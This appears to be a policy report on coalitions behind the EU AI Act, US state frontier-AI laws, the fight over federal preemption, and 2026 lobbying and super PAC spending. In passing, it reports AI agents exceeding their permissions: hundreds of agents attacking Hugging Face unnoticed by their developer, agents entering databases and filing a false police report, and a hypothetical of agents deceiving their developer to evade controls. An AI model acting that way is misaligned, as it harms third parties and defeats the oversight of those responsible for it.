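Its members also doubted whether a partial ban was worth having. After Commissioner Thierry Breton called the biometric rule "a full ban…with only three exceptions", Access Now replied that it was a guide to using the technology. The coalition argued that the Act could make some public facial recognition legal in the EU for the first time. The effect probably depends on the country, because a partial ban restricts police who already use live facial recognition freely but may encourage those who had no clear legal basis for it.

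### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The 2021 statement did not mention general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission had built its draft around particular uses, such as sorting job applications, so these models fit it poorly. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to these models in late 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's sudden popularity then made the subject hard for negotiators to avoid.

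Groups from both camps pressed for rules. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties lobbied Parliament to include the models, and Parliament did so in June 2023. The Future of Life Institute (2023) sent the trilogue negotiators recommendations on how to define the models, how to divide responsibility between their developers and the businesses that build on them, and when to require third-party assessment.

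That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, then the name for the most capable of these systems. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty, criticised the three governments in Amnesty International's *EU*. ControlAI also campaigned against exempting the models, arguing that this would leave small businesses liable for harm caused by models they had merely built on. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the exemption's defeat among the group's achievements. The group may have helped, but Amnesty, other campaigners and a Parliament that had already voted for rules helped too.

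The Act puts duties on every provider of general-purpose models and stricter ones on providers of models that pose a "systemic risk". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute estimated that the stricter duties would cover the 10 to 15 biggest models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*. AlgorithmWatch, which had lobbied on AI's environmental effects, got a requirement to document energy use added to the same part of the law.

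Amnesty and ControlAI wanted the same thing that November, but they seem to have worked separately. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) compares the arguments of two very active organisations and finds a basic split between older digital rights groups and newer, US-based groups concerned with existential and systemic risks. In an earlier version of the paper, she attributes the split to institutional, organisational and financial factors. She expects one idea of risk to prevail because civil society has so little influence in Brussels. The Act gives some reason to doubt this, since it puts impact assessments and the duties on powerful models in different chapters, and neither camp had to give up its provisions to make room for the other's. The two camps did compete for negotiators' time, and a joint campaign might have made better use of it.

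### Guidelines and a code of practice

Much of the Act's practical meaning depended on documents that officials and experts wrote after its adoption in 2024. The Commission gave outsiders only four weeks to comment on one of these, the guidelines explaining the Act's bans. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* still welcomes the guidelines and says they closed a dangerous loophole over what counts as national security. The coalition thus recovered a little of what it had lost in the trilogues.

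The voluntary code of practice tells providers of general-purpose models how they can comply with their binding duties under the Act. Both civil society groups and companies could comment on drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. They also complained to the European Ombudsman that two consultancies the Commission had hired to help with AI rules had a commercial interest in the AI market.

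The third draft of the code, due on 17 February 2025, was about a month late, and Uuk blamed industry pressure. In March, Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Legislators can object publicly when officials weaken a rule they voted for, so the relationships a coalition builds with them during a law's passage can still be useful afterwards. Meta refused to sign the code.

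A company that refuses to sign the code of practice is still bound by the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Now that these powers exist, a coalition can ask officials to use them.

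### The Omnibus

In autumn 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026. The agreement delayed the duties for high-risk uses in areas such as policing and education by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, although the campaigners' papers give the delay as fifteen months. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028.

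The coalition sought allies against the package. MLex's *EU AI simplification package risks 'loophole' in AI Act scope* reports that consumer and healthcare organisations joined a letter asking commissioners to preserve the Act's scope. Digital rights groups also worked with climate and labour campaigners, whose own protections the Commission wanted to cut, according to a briefing by the European AI & Society Fund. Van Dyke and Amos cite studies in which broad coalitions had a fairly good record of stopping changes. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations, describes how this coalition only limited the damage.

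After heavy industry lobbying, the original Act let developers decide that a system for use in a high-risk area was not itself high-risk, provided they said so in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop the database requirement, which would have left regulators unable to tell who had exempted themselves. Campaigners saved the requirement, but developers no longer have to state their reasons in the database or list the countries where they sell the system.

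They also kept the impact assessments, although users may now refer to existing data protection assessments for parts of them. They lost on two points. Machinery moved to separate product legislation after pressure from industry and the German government, and a duty to train staff became weaker. The package added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. EDRi and its partners considered the harms severe, but objected that legislators had rushed the bans and drafted the one on intimate images too broadly.

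The main argument for delay was that standards and guidance were not ready. This argument has some force, because a company cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. EDRi and its partners replied that the Commission should have provided guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. Unfinished standards also do not justify showing the public less information in the database.

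The delay may also last longer than it appears to, because a system on the market before December 2027 may be exempt from the full duties unless its developer substantially modifies it. This gives companies a reason to release products early.

The nine organisations asked Parliament to reject the whole package, including the parts they had improved. They feared that companies would learn to attack any safeguard after a law was adopted but before it applied. The Omnibus supports their fear, because legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which had not started, but kept the bans, which had applied since February 2025. *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law* notes that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change either. A coalition offered a strong duty with a late starting date should therefore treat the date as part of the bargain.

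### Staying in Brussels after the vote

Before the Act was finished, the European AI & Society Fund (2023) warned that "laws are not self-executing" and estimated that civil society would need at least three years of support, up to 2026, for research, technical assessments and advocacy training. That estimate is already too short because of the Omnibus.

A coalition also needs a say in how officials interpret the law. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum that includes civil society. According to CADE's *Civil society urges EU AI Office to establish Advisory Forum*, the forum still had no clear timetable in April 2026, when EDRi coordinated a letter from 35 organisations and researchers asking the Commission's AI Office to set it up. The Omnibus deal came a month later. ECNL has since coordinated rights groups' proposals for the forum's rules of procedure. Those rules matter because the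 forum could become another place for businesses to lobby, as ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* points out.

Few members have the resources to follow this work for years, so somebody has to read draft standards for them and tell them when a signature or a phone call would help. Chander led the coalition's core group for about three years, and losing such a person can set a coalition back if nobody else knows the officials and the text.

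In January 2026 EDRi received a two-year grant of €120,000 to run its AI coordination group, monitor how national authorities enforce the Act, and pursue complaints and court cases, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database*. That is €60,000 a year, which would pay for roughly one person, though EDRi may have other money for this work. The grant ends about a month after the first postponed duties are due to apply.

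## Coalitions behind US state laws on frontier AI

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted the first American state laws on frontier AI. The campaign for them began with a defeat in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The later laws are much less demanding. They require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, but each developer largely decides what its plan contains. Meanwhile, a more politically varied alliance stopped Congress from blocking state AI laws altogether.

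### SB 1047

In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and organising support. The legislator who introduces the bill is called its author. SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Its three sponsors came from different fields: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies on catastrophic risk, Encode Justice (now Encode) is a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action works on economic policy.

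The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Under the version that reached Newsom, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers of these models had to:

- secure the model against theft, write a detailed safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, all before training began
- test the model before release, and not release it if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon
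- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The central duty was to take reasonable care, which did not prescribe a particular technical method. The shutdown requirement was more prescriptive, but it applied only to copies the developer controlled. A state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

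A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could be fined up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model with $200 million in computing costs, the maximum fines would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one.

The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. It had little to do with preventing catastrophes, but it gave people who wanted public investment in AI a reason to support the bill. Other supporters included the state's labour federation, SAG-AFTRA, women's groups, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Elon Musk also backed the bill, calling the decision a "tough call". Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had won amendments but declined to explicitly support or oppose the amended bill. OpenAI, Google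 and Meta opposed the bill.

The opponents' coalition was also varied. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* is a joint letter from free-market think tanks, technology trade associations and the Bay Area Council, a regional business group. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat and former speaker of the US House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

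In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), the business coalition compared SB 1047 to making the designer of an engine guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with it. This overstated the bill, which required only reasonable care and treated anyone who retrained a model on a large enough scale as a developer in their own right. But the objection had some force for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers cannot easily foresee or prevent what strangers will do with a copy, and they would have found it hard to know in advance how much care a court would consider reasonable.

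The obstacle to California's SB 1047 came from outside the legislature. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour in the 80-member Assembly.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, not by what people used them for. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it unreasonable to apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

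Wiener replied that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that he would have welcomed these comments in time to change the bill. This was partly a complaint about Newsom, but it also points to a gap in the campaign, because the sponsors had persuaded both chambers without finding out, or being able to find out, what the governor would sign.

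Newsom's stated reasons probably do not fully explain the veto. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That law focused even more on large companies than SB 1047 did, but it required less of them.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published it in June 2025 and recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around their recommendations, which made it awkward for Newsom to call the bill unscientific.

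Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is the best record of the bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote this analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the day before the Assembly passed the bill.

To win over opponents, Wiener had already given up:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030
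- the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers (the Department of Technology can now only advise the legislature)
- nine-tenths of the maximum fine, which fell from $10 million to $1 million
- whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers
- publication of risk assessments for models that companies use internally, which now go to the state in confidential summaries.

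SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. Instead, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and publish a report with each new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The committee's analysis calls these requirements "a very light-touch approach".

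A company must follow the framework it writes, which is an advance on a voluntary pledge, but it can also rewrite that framework. A developer that had promised in its framework to pause could remove the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as the developer published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, but it defines these incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose most dangerous model was stolen could have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state until someone was hurt or killed. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

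The official list of supporters has 56 entries, three of which appear to be Encode under different names. It includes the state's labour federation, ironworkers, Common Sense Media (a children's media group), Mothers Against Media Addiction and many AI safety organisations. The University of California also supported the bill, perhaps because it was the preferred home for CalCompute. Anthropic, the only leading developer on the list, praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047.

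Five business groups opposed the bill, and four more wanted further amendments. The Chamber of Commerce, one of the four, had claimed a year earlier that no amount of fine-tuning could fix SB 1047. This time it thanked Wiener for his changes and argued about reporting deadlines and fines for paperwork errors.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

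### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, introduced the bill, and Encode supported it. The June version protected whistleblowers and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

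Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to decide on the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, which gives them leverage because sponsors who refuse risk a veto. City & State New York (2025) reported that talks seemed to have stalled before legislative leaders won some changes to Hochul's proposal.

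Hochul officially complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a common objection to technically neutral duties, which companies raise both sincerely and tactically. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

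The sponsors accepted most of California's wording, much lower fines and the loss of the whistleblower protections. They kept some useful additions, which the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours and describe their safety plans in more detail. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law and can issue rules. The office may matter more than the size of the fines because its staff will have the job of reading the plans.

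Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Legislators started from the California and New York laws and added the independent audits that Wiener had given up. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must undergo an audit every year from 2028, and the law sets rules for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and update them monthly on the response.

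Illinois's audits are less demanding than those SB 1047 would have required. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with duties set by the state, including the duty of reasonable care. A company with weak standards could therefore pass an Illinois audit easily, though the published report might embarrass it.

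The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so it had plenty of Republican support. Particle News, which summarises other outlets, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source developers. The law's general duties begin on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
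|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a more detailed framework and follow it | Publish a framework, follow it and have it audited |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
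| Maximum fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supporters | Encode, unions, actors, AI safety groups, Musk | Encode, unions, children's groups, AI safety groups, Anthropic | Gounardes and Bores, Encode | Legislators of both parties, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

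Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so in practice it may follow the strictest provisions in all three. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the three laws "essentially a national framework".

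In September 2026 California enacted further AI laws, which OpenAI and Anthropic backed. Only two years earlier OpenAI had opposed SB 1047.

### The fight over federal preemption

Federal law can override state law, so Congress could undo all of these victories. It came close to blocking enforcement of most state AI laws before the first of them. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws, by one vote. Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies could not comply with fifty different sets of rules and that a patchwork would help China.

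The moratorium's opponents agreed on little except that Congress should not block state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. Common Sense Media and other children's advocacy groups feared losing protections against harmful chatbots. Unions wanted states to be able to regulate AI at work. Steve Bannon and other populist conservatives saw the moratorium as a gift to large technology companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it.

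Their demand was unusually easy to share because each member was defending a different law, so they did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against copying musicians' voices, and a children's charity could support her without having a view on that law or on biological weapons.

Blackburn became the coalition's most important champion, though not a consistent one. At the end of June she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including some on child safety. Children's groups and conservatives attacked the compromise, and she withdrew from it within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

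The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he knew he had lost, and many other Republicans had been ready to accept it as part of the larger bill. The outcome depended on a handful of Republican votes, which a coalition without conservatives probably could not have won.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when Republican leaders in Congress considered adding it to the annual defence bill. The leaders dropped the idea in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. It also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state laws.

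An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop governors from signing new ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act "barely more than a week" later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), and presented it as a response to federal inaction. Illinois followed in July, when there was still no federal law on frontier AI. But states must now consider the cost of a lawsuit when they draft a bill.

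Trump's order also exempted child safety laws from the proposed federal override. If Congress adopted that exemption, children's groups would have much less to lose from preemption, and the 2025 alliance might split. AI safety groups would then have to persuade children's groups to defend laws on catastrophic risk on their own merits. Some children's groups have a reason to do so, since they endorsed SB 53.

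Campaigners may eventually want a federal law if it is strong enough. SB 53 allows for this by letting California accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict. A coalition could apply the same test in Congress and oppose any override of state law that would leave developers with weaker duties than they already have.

### Why the later bills passed

Broad support probably helped both SB 1047 and SB 53 through a busy legislature, as research on diverse coalitions would suggest, but it does not explain why the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and later signed SB 53. Unions, youth groups, AI researchers and AI safety organisations supported both bills. If anything, SB 1047 had more famous supporters, and it received slightly more votes in the Assembly.

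Wiener was also committed to both bills, but his commitment still mattered. Many legislators would have moved on to another subject after such a public defeat, and the sponsors would have had to find a new author. In New York, Gounardes and Bores probably saved the 72-hour deadline and the new office by rejecting Hochul's first offer. A committed legislator seems close to necessary for a strong campaign, but Wiener's defeat in 2024 shows that having one does not guarantee success.

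The governors of California and New York signed their states' laws only after the main duties had been weakened, so the change in demands is the best-supported explanation for those two laws. Newsom's working group also helped, because he could sign a bill based on his own experts' advice without appearing to reverse himself. SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 easier to pass by making it look moderate, though this can't be tested.

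AI companies' acceptance of a law is harder to separate from its weaker demands, since companies object less to laws that require less. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said it liked the lighter approach, but also feared that without a law, developers would have "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete.

Weaker demands cannot fully explain why these laws passed, because Illinois's law is stricter than California's, yet two leading developers backed it and almost no legislator voted against it. By 2026 the large developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so an audit added less to their costs than it would have in 2024, and it would also catch competitors who ignored their own promises. Trade groups still objected, which suggests that a coalition may only need to divide the industry.

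In the preemption fight, by contrast, the coalition did not weaken its demand, and it rejected the five-year compromise. Much of the technology industry was on the other side. The coalition's breadth, especially among Republicans, is a much better explanation of the outcome there than in California. The coalition also had the easier task of stopping a change, and it needed to win over only a few senators instead of a governor who could refuse on his own.

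None of the three state laws shows whether a broad coalition can impose a duty that all the leading developers oppose. A bill from outside AI safety may be a better test. California's labour federation sponsored it in 2026 to stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as a narrower version of a bill Newsom had vetoed the year before, with a broad group of industry associations opposed. The unions asked for less after the veto, even though they have far more members than any AI safety group.

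## Crises, elections and organised opposition

American campaigners had several opportunities in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents attacked another company, in September an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning about extinction, and in November Democrats regained Congress. By late November the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI. The companies had made voluntary commitments, and four nonprofit groups had asked a California court to freeze the development of more capable models.

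### Why timing matters

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers working on US health and transport policy to find out why governments suddenly take up subjects they have ignored for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he argues that three things must come together: a problem that people have noticed, a worked-out proposal, and favourable politics. These usually develop separately, and specialists may refine a proposal for a decade before anyone in power wants it.

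A policy window is the short period when somebody can connect all three. A disaster or an election can open one. It closes when officials think they have dealt with the problem, when an attempt at legislation fails, or when attention shifts to other issues. The Big Ask fits this account well, because Friends of the Earth already had its two-page bill when David Cameron needed a green policy.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or signals greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effects depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for over a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran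 aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months later. Hurricanes often did more damage, but few groups were pressing for measures to reduce it, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

Most of the time policy does not change, as Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues showed in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They picked lobbyists from federal disclosure records and asked each one which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, many of them obscure, whereas earlier researchers had tended to choose well-known disputes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues through two Congresses, from 1999 to 2002.

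After four years, policy had not changed at all on nearly 60 percent of the issues. It had changed significantly on about 28 percent and slightly on the rest, so when change came it was usually large. The 28 percent figure appears to be the source of the success rate that Magee reports. The side with more campaign contributions won only about half the time. Baumgartner and his colleagues explain that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, so the richer side has often got much of what it wanted before the lobbying starts. Senior officials were more useful allies than donors.

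These results are more than twenty years old, and no issue in the sample resembled frontier AI. But they suggest that opponents of a federal AI law can win by preventing a decision, while its supporters need a window and a proposal that is ready for it. (In the fight over federal preemption the advantage was the other way round.)

### The July attack and the September resignation

The attack on Hugging Face meets Birkland's definition fairly well. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The attack injured nobody, so its political importance came from what it suggested about later systems. OpenAI called it a "warning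 shot" in August.

People drew different lessons from it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he is right, the state can enforce existing law against a careless company. Many AI safety campaigners think no developer can reliably control such agents, which would justify limits on the whole industry. A focusing event does not settle this kind of argument, so a coalition has to persuade legislators of its interpretation while they are still paying attention.

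Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a different kind of event because it caused no harm and revealed no new accident. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions an Anthropic employee, apparently Coxon, who estimated a 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans". Insiders had given such estimates before, but this one came two months after an attack that had made loss of control easier to imagine.

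The incidents also continued, which probably did more to hold attention than either event could have alone. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports of agents that tried to hack a university library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

### A bill, calls to slow down and an Accord

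Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced an AI bill. Republicans still controlled Congress and both men are progressives, so the bill had little chance of passing before the election. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets, so any introduced in 2026 would need reintroducing in January 2027.

The companies moved faster. In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace its development and proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

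AI companies that agree to slow down without a law requiring it take a legal risk. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing CBS, describes a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. A statute requiring them all to slow down would largely remove this risk.

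On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that companies are to commission outside safety checks and track risks while they train and deploy models. The Accord sets no mandatory timeline or penalty, so a company that delays hiring an auditor, or never hires one, breaks no law.

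### Do voluntary measures relieve the pressure for law?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz used experiments to test how voters, environmental activists and government officials reacted to voluntary programmes by companies. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The participants were not facing an industry that had just had a public accident, and environmental harm differs from AI risk. But the Accord looks a lot like the programmes that had the strongest effect, since most of the leading American developers signed it.

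It also gave politicians a response they could cite. In Kingdon's account, a policy window can close because officials believe they have acted, whether or not they have solved the problem. A Republican senator worried about the Hugging Face attack could now tell constituents that the president had dealt with it.

Others did not consider the matter settled. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, and California followed in November. Those suing mostly distrusted the companies already, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what moderate legislators thought, whom the Accord was more likely to satisfy.

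Voluntary measures can also help a company in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, and in September it asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight. After that filing, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A judge may see less need for an urgent order against something the company has already stopped, even though the company would still decide when to start again.

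The Accord has probably reduced pressure on the White House and congressional Republicans more than on states. A coalition can limit the damage by treating the text as a starting point for negotiation and asking Congress to add a date, a penalty and an auditor the company does not choose.

### The super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The largest super PAC opposing strict AI rules is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. It wants light federal regulation that would replace state laws.

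Its founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to reward allies and punish critics in both parties. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, describes a central committee that works with one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in that year.

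Such a fund can influence legislators without spending much, because legislators may avoid a subject to keep its money out of their races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said this was the intention. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

The main opposing network, Public First, also has money from the AI industry, and its backers include Anthropic and Amodei. It supports stricter rules and has helped candidates of both parties, so a Republican who favours regulation does not have to rely on progressive donors. But Anthropic has its own preferences about regulation, and a campaign to freeze its research could hardly count on the same money. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both networks as "unabashed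 promoters of AI".

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group, describes itself as a body of workers and activists. The similarly named Guardrails Action wrote to candidates in October. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that the group used the letter to warn politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. That threat, which had no equivalent in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, may matter more to a candidate than another signature on a list.

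The letter's timing weakened the threat. It became public on 7 October, less than four weeks before the election and long after the primaries, when progressives could most easily have backed a challenger. The threat also meant little to conservatives, who do not expect progressive support.

| | Aim | Main backers | Reported spending | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 congressional candidates won; two races undecided at the time |
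| Public First | Stricter AI rules | Anthropic, Amodei and others | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 congressional candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger AI rules and opposition to industry-backed candidates | Describes itself as workers and activists | More than $1 million | Helped to oppose at least three losing candidates |

### What the money achieved

Based on the table, the win rate was about 85 percent for Leading the Future and 59 percent for Public First. Neither figure measures influence. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. Supporting these candidates may still help a donor, for example by getting a phone call returned, but it doesn't add a vote for the donor's side in Congress.

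*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs changed tactics when they met opposition from both parties. By Sledge's count, which HR NEWS summarises, the two largest networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Few people vote in primaries, so advertising may have more effect there. The networks may also have wanted to avoid drawing attention to their unpopular donors.

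The most expensive primary involved Alex Bores, who had introduced New York's RAISE Act and was running for a Democratic nomination in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost in June. Outside money probably didn't decide the race, since more of it was spent on his side, but his defeat was still a warning to other state legislators.

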